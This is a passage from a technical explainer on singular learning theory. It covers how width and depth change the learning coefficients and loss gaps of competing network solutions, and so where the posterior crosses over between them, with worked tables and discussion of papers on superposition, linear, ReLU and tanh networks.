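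Peng and colleagues attribute the $1/D$ curve to averaging. In their softmax model, each layer makes its own prediction from the same prompt, and the output is the average. Errors that differ between layers partly cancel, while errors that all layers share remain and set the minimum loss. On the same pair of tasks, the type of attention determines whether the model finds an exact solution, approximates one gradually or continues to fail.

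### When features share dimensions

The six-input network of Chen and colleagues is a small example of *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore measured how loss changes with width in a similar network with up to 10,240 features. They used weight decay, a training term that shrinks or enlarges the weights, to control how many features the network represents.

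With weak superposition, the network represents each of the most frequent features in its own dimension and ignores the others, much as the pentagon ignores one input. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is now a number above 1, the loss falls as $M^{-(\alpha-1)}$.

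With strong superposition, every feature has its own direction, but the directions overlap. When there are many more directions than dimensions, the squared overlap between two directions is typically about $1/M$. The error is proportional to the squared overlap, so the loss falls as $1/M$ for a wide range of feature frequencies. It falls faster when the frequencies are very uneven.

The two arrangements therefore respond differently to extra width. Suppose $\alpha = 1.5$ and, at some width, ignoring features gives a loss of 0.40 while sharing dimensions gives 0.20. Making the network four times as wide halves the loss from ignoring features to 0.20 and quarters the loss from sharing dimensions to 0.05. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15 even though the more accurate solution improved by the larger factor, so comparing exponents alone can give the wrong direction for the change in the gap.

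Liu and colleagues also fitted the losses of four families of open language models and found a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 that strong superposition predicts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the supporting measurements come from the models' output layer and do not show what causes the scaling in the rest of the network.

### Tasks that need a minimum depth

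For some tasks, a network with too few layers cannot carry out the algorithm. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved this in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* for strings made of alternating blocks of two letters, such as *aabbba*, which has three blocks. Each layer can count how often some condition held earlier in the string, and recognising more blocks requires more levels of nested counting. For transformers that round most numbers to a fixed precision, they showed that $k$ layers can recognise strings of exactly $k+2$ blocks but not $k+3$.

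Their experiments largely match the predictions. On four blocks, trained networks reached 22% accuracy with one layer and 100% with two. On five blocks, accuracy was 11%, 51% and 100% with one, two and three layers. The match is weaker for longer patterns. Ten layers should be enough for twelve blocks, but the trained ten-layer network reached only 62%. A failed training run therefore does not prove that a network cannot implement an algorithm.

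The minimum depth can also depend on the width. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied depth-first search, which follows one path through a network of linked points until it hits a dead end and then backtracks. The prompt lists the links as pairs of points, and a basic step of the search is finding where a given point leads. With two layers, the first can copy each link's starting point to the position of its end point, an intermediate step that a single layer lacks, and the second can then look up the right end point.

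Ma and Sojoudi measured size as the number of heads times width times numerical precision. For $V$ densely linked points, they proved that one layer needs a size of at least order $V^2$, while two layers can do the whole search with order $V\log V$. For 1,000 points, these are about 1,000,000 and 7,000, before constant factors. More layers let the network look further ahead, from 2 steps with three layers to 9 with six in Ma and Sojoudi's construction.

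The saving is in width and precision, not in parameter count, because both the one-layer and the two-layer network contain weight matrices with on the order of $V^2$ entries. A prediction based only on parameter count would therefore not reflect this difference.

Longer inputs can raise the minimum depth as well. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that for some sequential problems, no fixed depth is enough for inputs of every length, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory. For one class of problems, the depth their theory requires closely matched the depth transformers needed in training. A network may therefore be deep enough to run an algorithm on short inputs but not on longer ones.

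Layers beyond the minimum need not change the algorithm. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that transformers of different depths use the same inference algorithm, belief propagation, and spread its steps over however many layers they have. This supports treating belief propagation as the same solution at each depth, which is necessary for comparing its loss across model sizes.

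### Why a whole model's scaling law is not enough

Researchers have measured far more loss curves for whole models than for single algorithms. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla language models with separate terms for width, depth and data. The width term of the excess loss scaled as width to the power −0.98 ± 0.08, and the depth term as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. Applying such a curve to each solution can fail for several reasons.

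A whole-model curve gives only the loss of whichever solution the network uses. In the worked example, the lowest available loss stays at 1.00, the simple solution's loss, up to 10,000 parameters, and is $0.90 + 10/\sqrt{N}$, the complex solution's loss, after that. Measuring only the lowest loss would therefore miss the complex solution in small networks and the simple one in large networks.

A language model's loss is also an average over many kinds of prediction. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 60 models, with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The average loss followed a smooth power law in model size. As model size increased, the loss on a single token typically stayed level, dropped over a narrow range of sizes and then levelled off. Different tokens dropped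 at different sizes, and averaging over them produced the smooth curve. So even when the average loss follows a power law, the loss on the tokens that a particular algorithm predicts may not.

Averaging also makes a single algorithm's contribution hard to detect. Suppose two solutions differ by 0.05 in loss, but only on 1% of tokens. Their average losses then differ by 0.0005. The Chinchilla fit has a mean error of 0.4%, which is 0.008 on a loss of 2, or 16 times that difference.

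Even the loss on a fixed set of predictions can combine parts that scale differently. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) split the loss of 32 models into three components and found that only one followed a power law in model size. The other two stayed largely the same.

Whole-model laws may still help predict the shape of a single algorithm's loss curve. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of transformers determine the exponents, with excess loss falling as one over width and one over depth, while the data and the details of the architecture change the coefficients. Their argument does not establish that a single algorithm follows the same exponents. Even if it does, we would still have to measure that algorithm's coefficient and floor. An error in either can greatly change the size at which two algorithms'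 losses are equal. In the worked example, changing the coefficient from 10 to 20, or the floor from 0.90 to 0.95, raises that size from 10,000 parameters to 40,000.

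## Finding how each solution's degeneracy changes with width and depth

The worked example used a complexity gap of 100 for every model size. In a real network, both solutions' values of $\lambda$ depend on width and depth, though usually much less strongly than the parameter count does. Mathematicians have calculated this dependence for a few families of networks.

### Why extra parameters can leave λ unchanged

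Consider a network with one input, one output, $h$ hidden neurons and no activation function. It computes

$$f(x) = (a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_hb_h)\,x.$$

The network has $2h$ parameters, but the data constrain only one number, the sum in brackets. The network's $\lambda$ is therefore 1/2 at every width, while half the parameter count is $h$.

Larger linear networks multiply matrices instead of single numbers. With 10 inputs and 10 outputs, the product has 100 entries, so matching a given map imposes at most 100 constraints on the weights, however many weights there are. $\lambda$ is therefore at most 50.

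Maps of lower *rank*, the number of independent directions a map passes from input to output, impose fewer constraints. Specifying a rank-$r$ map between two 10-dimensional spaces takes $r(20-r)$ numbers, which is 51 for rank 3 and 75 for rank 5. If the hidden layer is exactly as wide as the rank, these are the only constraints and $\lambda$ is half their number, 25.5 or 37.5. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* compared this formula with sampling estimates in a larger linear network.

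A wider hidden layer has spare directions, which must add nothing to the output. Suppose there are $s$ of them, and let $m = 10 - r$ be the number of input directions, and also of output directions, that the map does not use. The spare directions cancel if the first matrix sends the unused inputs only into some $k$ of them and the second matrix ignores those $k$. This takes $m(s-k)$ constraints on the first matrix and $mk$ on the second. But the choice of which $k$ directions to use is free, and that removes $k(s-k)$ constraints, leaving

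$$ms - k(s-k).$$

The count is lowest when $k$ is about half of $s$. For a rank-3 map in a 200-parameter network with a hidden width of 10, $m = s = 7$, so the spare directions add $49 - 12 = 37$ constraints to the original 51. $\lambda$ is half the total of 88, or 44.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, showed that half the number of constraints equals $\lambda$ for linear networks of any depth. For other models, such as the one-parameter loss $w^4$, it is only an upper bound on $\lambda$.

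### Aoyagi's formula

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi were simplifying an earlier result by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, states it for a linear network with any number of weight matrices, when the data come from a map of rank $r$ plus Gaussian noise. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract $r$ from every width, including the numbers of inputs and outputs.
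2. Keep the smallest $\ell + 1$ of these reduced widths, $m_1, \dots, m_{\ell+1}$. Choose $\ell$ so that their sum $S$ is at least $\ell$ times the largest one kept and less than $\ell$ times any left out.
3. Let $b$ be the remainder when $S$ is divided by $\ell$. Then

$$\lambda = \frac{r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}} - r)}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{S^2}{\ell} - \sum_j m_j^2\right) + \frac{b(\ell-b)}{4\ell},$$

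where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The first term covers the map itself, the second covers the spare directions, and the third corrects for rounding.

For rank 3 and one hidden layer of width 10, the three reduced widths are all 7, so $\ell = 2$, $S = 21$ and $b = 1$. The formula gives $\lambda = 25.5 + 18.375 + 0.125 = 44$, as before. For rank 5, the reduced widths are all 5, and $\lambda = 37.5 + 9.375 + 0.125 = 47$. Biases would add 5 to both values and leave the gap at 3.

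The exact values also help researchers test sampling methods such as the one in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024).

### A rank-3 and a rank-5 solution

Suppose the simpler solution is a rank-3 map, the more complex one is a rank-5 map, and the loss gap is 0.01. This is the gap if the target has rank 5, its two weakest directions each have strength 0.1, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. Every network in the table can represent both maps exactly, so the loss gap is the same in each. The crossovers leave out lower-order terms.

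| Hidden layers | Parameters | λ, rank 3 | λ, rank 5 | Gap | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of width 5 | 100 | 32 | 37.5 | 5.5 | 4,644 |
| One of width 10 | 200 | 44 | 47 | 3 | 2,326 |
| One of width 15 | 300 | 49.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 282 |
| One of width 16 | 320 | 50 | 50 | 0 | None |
| None | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | None |
| Two of width 10 | 300 | 42 | 46 | 4 | 3,232 |
| Six of width 10 | 700 | 39.5 | 45 | 5.5 | 4,644 |

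Widening the single hidden layer moves the crossover to a smaller sample size. Each extra neuron adds one more constraint to the rank-3 solution than to the rank-5 solution, so the complexity gap shrinks by 0.5. The gap is $8 - h/2$ for widths $h$ from 5 to 16. From width 16 onwards, both solutions have the maximum complexity of 50, and the rank-5 solution leads at every sample size.

Adding layers of width 10 has the opposite effect on the gap. More matrices provide more places to cancel the spare directions, which lowers both values of $\lambda$. The rank-3 solution has seven spare directions in each layer and the rank-5 solution has five, so $\lambda$ falls further for rank 3. The values stop changing at seven matrices.

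The parameter count alone does not predict the crossover. Two networks in the table have 300 parameters, but the one with a single wide layer crosses over at 282 examples and the one with two narrower layers at 3,232.

The order of the hidden layers makes no difference to $\lambda$, a result that Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found surprising. For example, a network with hidden widths of 5, 20 and 20 has 750 parameters and one with widths of 20, 5 and 20 has 600, but both have $\lambda = 32$ for rank 3 and 37.5 for rank 5. A single hidden layer of width 5 gives the same values, so the narrowest layer alone determines $\lambda$ in these cases.

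Depth also has no effect on $\lambda$ if every hidden layer is wide enough. With all hidden widths at 20, both solutions have $\lambda = 50$ for any number of layers. The delay that extra depth causes in the table therefore depends on the layers being fairly narrow.

### How far to trust these crossovers

Aoyagi's theorem also gives the multiplicity $m$ in Watanabe's $-(m-1)\log\log n$ term. In most of the table, the two solutions have the same multiplicity, so this term cancels. But with seven matrices, the multiplicity is 1 for rank 3 and 11 for rank 5. At 4,644 examples, the extra term favours rank 5 by about 21, which offsets nearly half of the 46 by which its higher $\lambda$ favours rank 3. Including this term alone moves the crossover from 4,644 to about 2,190, slightly earlier than with two matrices. The constant part of the expansion then adds back $\log 10!$, or about 15, along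 with other amounts that are hard to calculate. So the complexity gap widens between two and seven matrices, but the formula does not establish whether the crossover comes later, or by how much. The delay from two matrices to three is more certain, because the two solutions have equal multiplicities in each of those networks.

The same map can also have different values of $\lambda$ at different weights. In the constraint count for rank 3 and width 10, choosing $k = 0$, 1, 2 or 3 gives a $\lambda$ of 50, 47, 45 or 44, respectively. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest value, which the posterior favours with enough data, but a particular trained network may have settled at weights with a higher one. At $k = 0$, the rank-3 solution's $\lambda$ of 50 exceeds the rank-5 solution's 47, so measuring a single network could make the rank-3 solution appear more complex than the rank-5 solution. *From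 Global to Local* (2025) shows how to calculate $\lambda$ at any exact solution of a linear network.

A more basic problem is that the two $\lambda$ columns assume different targets. Aoyagi's value for rank 3 holds when the true map has exactly rank 3. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) explains that a linear network with one hidden layer has no local minima apart from the global ones. If the true map has rank 5, the best rank-3 map is therefore a saddle, and the loss falls as soon as the weights start to represent a fourth direction.

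The example therefore represents a target whose last two directions are too weak to detect in a small sample. With 10 examples, ignoring them adds only $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ to the free energy, and the data look much as they would if the target had rank 3. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) makes a similar allowance for nonlinear networks: its result still holds if the mismatch between the model and the truth shrinks faster than $1/n$. With 4,644 examples, however, ignoring the two directions adds 46, which is far from negligible. The table uses the rank-3 value well beyond the sample sizes for which theory justifies it, so its crossovers illustrate the effect of a changing complexity gap but are not precise predictions.

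The prior can make the saddle into a proper minimum. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) reports that an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, does this for some lower-rank solutions. A Gaussian prior acts as such a penalty. Suppose the network is missing one direction of strength 0.1, and let $a$ and $b$ be the weights that would carry it through two matrices. Near zero, a standard normal prior and $n$ examples give a free-energy cost of

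$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2) - 0.1\,n\,ab.$$

This has a minimum at zero only if $n$ is below 10. With three matrices, the second term becomes $-0.1\,n\,abc$, which is smaller than the quadratic penalty when the weights are small enough. Zero is then a local minimum at every sample size, though the region around it shrinks as $n$ grows. Treating the lower-rank map as a separate solution is therefore easier to justify in a network with three or more matrices.

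Linear networks are also unusually simple. *From Global to Local* warns that they do not show the full degeneracy possible in other models, and that extrapolations from them should account for this.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU neuron outputs its total input when that input is positive, and zero otherwise. For networks with one hidden layer of these neurons, Aoyagi derives an exact $\lambda$ by dividing the input space into regions where the network is linear. The neurons form groups, each with the $\lambda$ of a small linear network. The full network's $\lambda$ is the sum of these values, and neurons that never activate add nothing to it.

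For example, an active neuron with 10 inputs, a bias and one output has 12 parameters. If it forms a group of its own, it contributes 5.5 to $\lambda$, half of 11. There are 11 constraints instead of 12 because rescaling the neuron, such as by doubling the incoming weights and bias while halving the outgoing weight, leaves the function unchanged.

For deeper ReLU networks, Nagayasu and Watanabe proved an upper bound. They assumed that a smaller ReLU network generated the data and asked how the free energy behaves in a larger one. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, then

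$$\lambda \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times (\text{number of parameters in the smaller network}).$$

The bound does not grow as the larger network gains neurons or layers. The proof constructs a set of good parameter settings and measures its volume. Weights that copy the smaller network must lie within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of their correct values, so each adds the usual $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ to the free energy. The other weights can vary over a fixed range, so they add no $\log n$ term. Negative incoming weights and biases keep the extra neurons switched off, and positive weights make the extra layers act as linear maps that later weights can undo. Other good settings may exist outside this set and would lower the free energy further, so the argument gives an upper bound, not an exact value.

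Suppose the smaller network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and one output, which makes 61 parameters. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 12,001 parameters, but its $\lambda$ for the same function is at most 30.5. Adding more layers, each at least 5 neurons wide, leaves the bound at 30.5.

With unbounded inputs, the bound also depends on the width of the first hidden layer. An extreme input may activate a neuron in that layer, so the proof requires the neuron's outgoing weights to stay close to zero instead. In the example, the 995 extra neurons raise the bound to 528, which is still less than a tenth of half the parameter count.

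### Smooth activation functions

For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derived a bound that depends on the function's Taylor expansion. Take a spare neuron that uses tanh, with incoming weight $b$ and outgoing weight $a$. Its output is

$$a\tanh(bx) = abx - \tfrac{1}{3}ab^3x^3 + \dots$$

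For the spare neurons to add nothing, $ab$, $ab^3$, and so on must each sum to zero over all of them. If every $b$ is small, the later sums are already close to zero, so keeping the incoming weights small takes the place of many separate constraints.

Kurumadani compares the calculation to shopping. The budget is the number of incoming weights on the spare neurons. Each term in the expansion has items for sale, each priced at the term's power. The shopper buys the cheapest items first, up to the number of outgoing weights, and may buy a fraction of the last one. The upper bound on $\lambda$ is half the number of items bought, plus half the number of parameters in the neurons the function needs.

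In a network with one input, one output and 100 tanh neurons, all the neurons are spare when the target is the zero function. The bound on $\lambda$ is half the number of powers in the activation function's expansion that can be added, starting from the lowest, before their sum exceeds the number of spare neurons. For tanh the powers are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first ten sum to exactly 100, so $\lambda$ is at most 5, compared with half the parameter count of 100. The expansion of $e^x - 1$ includes every power, so about 13.6 of them fit within the same total, counting the last one fractionally, which gives $\lambda = 6.8$.

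With a single input, Kurumadani's bound equals the known exact values of $\lambda$ for the zero function and for a more complex function that needs one tanh neuron, so we can calculate the gap between these two solutions in a nonlinear network. With 11 hidden neurons, $\lambda$ is 1.64 for the zero function and 2.57 for the more complex one, a gap of 0.93. With 101 neurons, the values are 5.02 and 6, a gap of 0.98. Both values rise considerably with width, but the gap hardly changes. At a loss gap of 0.01, the crossover moves only from about 590 examples to about 630.

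As in the linear example, each $\lambda$ is calculated as if its own solution were the true function. Extra width removes the complexity gap in the linear network, but in the tanh network the gap approaches 1, half the number of parameters in the one neuron that the function needs. The ceiling of 50 explains the difference. At any width, a linear network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs can represent only 100 independent numbers, whereas each new tanh neuron allows new functions. The quadratic networks of Cullen and colleagues also have a ceiling.

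### Very wide networks

In a wide network, $\lambda$ depends heavily on which layers are trained. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) compares two ways of training a tanh network with $M$ inputs, $H$ hidden neurons and $N$ outputs. The first method fixes the first layer at random values and trains only the last, while the second trains both layers. In both cases the target is the zero function, so the network needs none of its hidden neurons.

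When only the last layer learns, the model is an ordinary linear regression on fixed features, and $\lambda$ is exactly $HN/2$, half the number of trainable parameters. When both layers learn, Watanabe proves that for large $H$

$$\lambda \le \alpha(M)\,H^{M/(M+1)}N^{1/(M+1)}, \qquad \alpha(M) = \frac{M}{2}\left(\frac{2}{(M-1)!}\right)^{1/(M+1)}.$$

With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, training only the last layer gives $\lambda = 500{,}000$. Training both layers doubles the number of trainable parameters to two million but lowers $\lambda$ to at most 13,737, because a network with adjustable features has many more ways to make them cancel.

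The bound's growth with width depends on the number of inputs. Doubling the width multiplies it by 1.41 with one input, 1.59 with two and 1.99 with 100. For one input and one output, Watanabe also quotes an exact formula,

$$\lambda = \frac{H + q^2 + q}{4q + 2},$$

where $q$ is $\sqrt{H}$ rounded down. It gives 5 for 100 hidden neurons, in agreement with Kurumadani's rule, and grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}/2$. With many inputs and a single output, the general bound is higher than $HN/2$ and so does not show that training both layers lowers $\lambda$. A separate inequality does cover that case: for any data and any sample size, the free energy with both layers trained is no higher than the average free energy with a random fixed first layer.

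Watanabe argues that if the first layer is fixed, the posterior does not switch abruptly between solutions as data accumulates. Some ways of making a network wider keep its features close to their initial values, so a crossover found in a small network that learns its features may not occur in one widened this way.

Width can also affect the term that the crossover equation treats as a constant. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) studies mean-field scaling, in which each neuron contributes less as the network widens but the features can still change. The prior probability of reaching a given error on a target then falls roughly as $e^{-Hs}$, where $H$ is the width and $s$ depends on the target and the permitted error. This adds about $Hs$ to the free energy, an amount that grows with width even if the amount of data stays the same. If $s$ differed by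 only 0.01 between two solutions, their free energies would differ by 10 at a width of 1,000. At 1,000 examples, a complexity gap of about 1.4 would produce the same difference. Using the same constant at different widths could therefore give a badly wrong crossover, even with the correct $\lambda$ for both solutions.

### Depth without extra parameters

Depth can lower $\lambda$ even when the number of parameters stays the same. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents an algorithm that calculates $\lambda$ exactly for a broad class of two-parameter models, and applies it to networks that use the same two-by-two weight matrix in every layer and square each value between layers. All four entries of the matrix depend on the same two parameters and are zero when both parameters are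 zero. The target is the zero function.

With one to five layers, $\lambda$ at that point is 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. Each layer squares the output of the previous one and multiplies it by the weights again. If the weights have size $t$, the output therefore scales as $t$ with one layer, $t^3$ with two, $t^7$ with three and $t^{2^L-1}$ with $L$. The loss near zero becomes extremely flat, and $\lambda$ falls in proportion:

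$$\lambda = \frac{3}{4(2^L - 1)}.$$

This result covers only one solution, so it does not give a complexity gap. If a competing solution constrained both parameters in the ordinary way, with $\lambda = 1$ at every depth, the gap would widen from 0.25 with one layer to 0.98 with five, and at a fixed loss gap the crossover would come later in deeper networks. The formula does not apply directly to ordinary deep networks, which have separate weights in each layer.

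### Why bounds on λ do not bound the gap

The results for deep ReLU networks, most smooth activation functions, and wide networks with both layers trained are all upper bounds. If $\lambda_1 \le 50$ and $\lambda_2 \le 50$, we know only that the gap $\lambda_2 - \lambda_1$ is between −50 and 50. Showing that the gap is small requires an upper bound for the more complex solution and a lower bound for the simpler one, and showing that it is large requires the reverse.

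Subtracting one upper bound from another can give the wrong answer even when both bounds are fairly close. Kurumadani's rule also applies to linear networks, for which Aoyagi gives exact values. With 10 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, the rule gives 50 for both the rank-3 and the rank-5 solution. The exact values are 44 and 47, so the bounds are too high by only 14% and 6%, but subtracting them gives a difference of 0 instead of 3. At a loss gap of 0.01, the rank-5 solution would then appear to lead from the start, whereas the exact values give a crossover at 2,326 examples.

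The error can also change with model size, which would distort a trend. For the same linear networks with rank 3, the rule gives a bound of 32.5 at width 5, where the exact value of $\lambda$ is 32, and a bound of 50 at width 10, where $\lambda$ is 44. The bound therefore rises by 17.5 while $\lambda$ rises by 12. Sampling estimates can have the same problem. In the two-parameter networks of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, they were too low by 10% with one layer and by 75% with five.

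## Combining both gaps to predict the crossover and the order at another size

Increasing a network's size can change both its loss gap and its complexity gap, so the direction the crossover moves depends on which gap changes more.

### Comparing percentage changes

Without the constant, the crossover depends only on the ratio $\Delta\lambda/\Delta L$ and moves later when that ratio rises. This gives a simple rule for a change of size:

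- If the complexity gap grows by a larger percentage than the loss gap, the crossover moves later.
- If the loss gap grows by a larger percentage, the crossover moves earlier.
- If both grow by the same percentage, it stays where it is.

In the earlier example, the loss gap rises from 0.05 to 0.09 between 40,000 and a million parameters. With the complexity gap fixed at 100, the crossover falls from about 19,800 examples to 10,300. If the complexity gap instead grows as $N^{0.25}$, where $N$ is the parameter count, it rises from 100 to about 224. This 124% increase is larger than the loss gap's 80%, so the crossover moves later, to about 25,000 examples.

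Two sizes do not show the whole pattern, however. The table extends the same assumptions to other sizes.

| Parameters | Loss gap | Complexity gap | Crossover | Crossover with the complexity gap fixed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,100 | 0.009 | 74 | 93,400 | 129,000 |
| 40,000 | 0.050 | 100 | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| 90,000 | 0.067 | 122 | 18,000 | 14,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.090 | 224 | 25,200 | 10,300 |
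| 100,000,000 | 0.099 | 707 | 80,700 | 9,200 |

As networks grow, the crossover moves earlier up to 90,000 parameters and later after that. At 40,000 parameters, adding 1% more parameters raises the loss gap by 0.5% and the complexity gap by 0.25%. At a million parameters, the same 1% still raises the complexity gap by 0.25%, but it raises the loss gap by only 0.06% because that gap is approaching its ceiling of 0.10. Extrapolating from the two smallest networks, where the crossover falls from 93,400 to 19,800, would therefore give the wrong direction for the largest ones.

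The rule leaves out the constant, which may also change with size. One way to include it is to put the old crossover, 19,800 examples, into the new network's equation. At that point, the complex solution in the million-parameter network gains about 1,780 from its better fit and loses about 2,210 from its higher $\lambda$. Without the constant, the simple solution is therefore ahead by about 430, so the crossover has moved later unless the new constant favours the complex solution by more than that. The constant matters more when the gaps are small. If both gaps between the pentagon and the hexagon doubled and the constant stayed at 2.75, the crossover would move from 601 to 524, even though the ratio of the gaps stayed the same.

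### Three solutions and the lower convex boundary

With three or more solutions, crossovers between pairs are not enough to predict the order, because a third solution may already be ahead when two others cross. A plot of loss against $\lambda$ makes this easier to see. Dividing the free energy by $n$, again without the constant, gives

$$\frac{F}{n} = L + \frac{\log n}{n}\,\lambda.$$

At a given sample size, points with the same free energy lie on a straight line with slope $-\log n/n$. The preferred solution is the first point this line touches as it slides up from below all the points. More data makes the line flatter, so it touches points further to the right, with higher $\lambda$ and lower loss.

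A straight line moved up from below can touch only the lower convex boundary, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the points. A solution above this boundary never has the lowest free energy, whatever the sample size. Chen and colleagues derived the same condition for a sequence of switches with equal constants, where each step in the plot must be less steep than the one before.

In an example with three solutions, A has $\lambda = 10$ and a loss of 1.0, B has $\lambda = 20$ and a loss of 0.6, and C has $\lambda = 60$ and a loss of 0.4. The slope from A to B is −0.04 and the slope from B to C is −0.005, so B is on the boundary. The posterior switches from A to B near 120 examples and from B to C near 1,460. A and C also have equal free energies near 520 examples, but B's free energy is about 146 lower there, so that crossing has no visible effect.

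If a smaller model carries out B's algorithm poorly, with a loss of 0.9, while A and C are unchanged, the slope from A to B is −0.01 and the slope from B to C is −0.0125. The second slope is steeper, so B lies above the boundary and the posterior moves directly from A to C at about 520 examples. At that point B has roughly 1/30,000 of the posterior weight of either A or C. Comparing only A and B would predict a switch to B at 647 examples, but C already has more weight than both by then.

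The straight line from A to C passes through a loss of 0.88 at $\lambda = 20$. B becomes a stage as soon as its loss falls below that value, and the stage is very short at first.

| B's loss | Switch from A to B | Switch from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | None (A to C at 521) | None |
| 0.87 | 474 | 535 |
| 0.80 | 282 | 647 |
| 0.60 | 120 | 1,457 |

B can also drop out because its $\lambda$ rises. With a loss of 0.6, it stays on the boundary only while its $\lambda$ is below about 43. A larger model can also skip B even if B itself does not change. For example, if B's loss is 0.87 and C's falls from 0.40 to below 0.35, the line from A to C passes below B. The order stays the same if every loss gap grows by one common factor and every complexity gap by another, because the boundary keeps the same corners and only the sample sizes change.

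The rule is less reliable when the constants are unequal. In the example with a loss of 0.9, B could still lead near 520 examples if its constant were lower than those of A and C by more than about 10. The rule may therefore be wrong about a stage that it narrowly excludes or a short stage that it predicts.

The boundary also describes only the posterior, so a stage that is missing from it can still appear during training. In the six-input network, the pentagon variant with a fixed sixth output has the same $\lambda$ as the hexagon and a higher loss. It therefore lies directly above the hexagon in the plot and should never have the highest posterior probability. Yet Chen and colleagues saw SGD move from the ordinary pentagon to this variant. At their training size of 1,000 examples, their losses and prior constants give odds of about 30 to 1 in favour of the ordinary pentagon, so the move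 raised the free energy even though it lowered the loss.

### Modular arithmetic at three depths

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small transformer skipped a stage found in larger ones. Each prompt contains up to 32 examples of a rule $z = ax + by \bmod 29$, where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. Each of the 841 possible pairs $(a, b)$ defines a task, and the model has to infer the pair from the examples. He and colleagues trained models with two, four and six layers on some of the tasks and some of the input pairs $(x, y)$, and tested them on the rest.

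In the six-layer model, three of the outcomes form a rough sequence. First, the model succeeds only on tasks and inputs from its training data. Next, it also handles new inputs, but only for tasks it has trained on, which He and colleagues explain as picking the right task from a stored list. With 256 or more training tasks, it can also solve new tasks by working out the rule from the prompt. According to He and colleagues, the two-layer model goes directly from memorising to solving new tasks because it has so little capacity.

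This resembles the example in which B's loss is too high in a small model. A network with little room to store tasks would carry out the stored-list algorithm poorly, which could lift that algorithm's point above the boundary. The experiment does not test this explanation, because He and colleagues did not estimate $\lambda$ or measure the loss each algorithm could achieve at each depth. They varied the number of tasks and the fraction of input pairs used in training. Adding tasks changes the data source, so it moves the points in the plot, whereas adding examples from one source only flattens the line.

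There are also reasons to doubt that the stage is missing. According to an appendix to the same paper, the four outcomes seen at six layers (the fourth is solving new tasks only on familiar inputs) also occur at the other depths. He and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay using two-layer models and reused them for the deeper ones, so some of the differences may come from training settings instead of depth.

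The solution used in the last stage also differs with depth. With around ten examples in the prompt, the two-layer model still uses what He and colleagues call *ratio matching*. If the new input is a multiple of an earlier one, the model multiplies the earlier answer by the same number. For example, if the prompt gives the answer for $(2, 3)$, the answer for $(4, 6)$ is twice that, mod 29. The four-layer model can also add examples together. From the answers for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, it can find the answer for $(5, 7)$ by adding five times the first to seven times the second.

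The two algorithms have different limits on accuracy. The second algorithm can answer every input from any two examples that are not multiples of each other. Ratio matching needs an earlier example with the same ratio as the input, out of 30 possible ratios, and 31 random examples include one only about 65% of the time. A calculation that treated "solves new tasks" as one solution at both depths would therefore compare the losses of two different algorithms.

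With 256 training tasks, adding layers did not consistently favour the more general solution. The two-layer model failed to solve new tasks from the prompt. The four-layer model ended training with a balance between memorising and generalising. The six-layer model first improved on new tasks, then lost much of that ability as it shifted towards memorising.

### When width grows along with the data

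All these calculations fix the network's size and increase the amount of data. In practice, developers often increase both. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues note in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) that training language models uses computing power most efficiently when parameters and tokens are scaled in equal proportion.

Watanabe's expansion does not cover changes in model size. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that the expansion's remainder is bounded only for a fixed model, without explicit control at a finite sample size. The remainder may grow with the model. When the loss is quadratic around its minimum, the factor of $(2\pi)^{d/2}$ alone, where $d$ is the number of parameters, changes the free energy by about 0.92 per parameter. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, this contribution,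 which the expansion treats as constant, grows as fast as the loss term.

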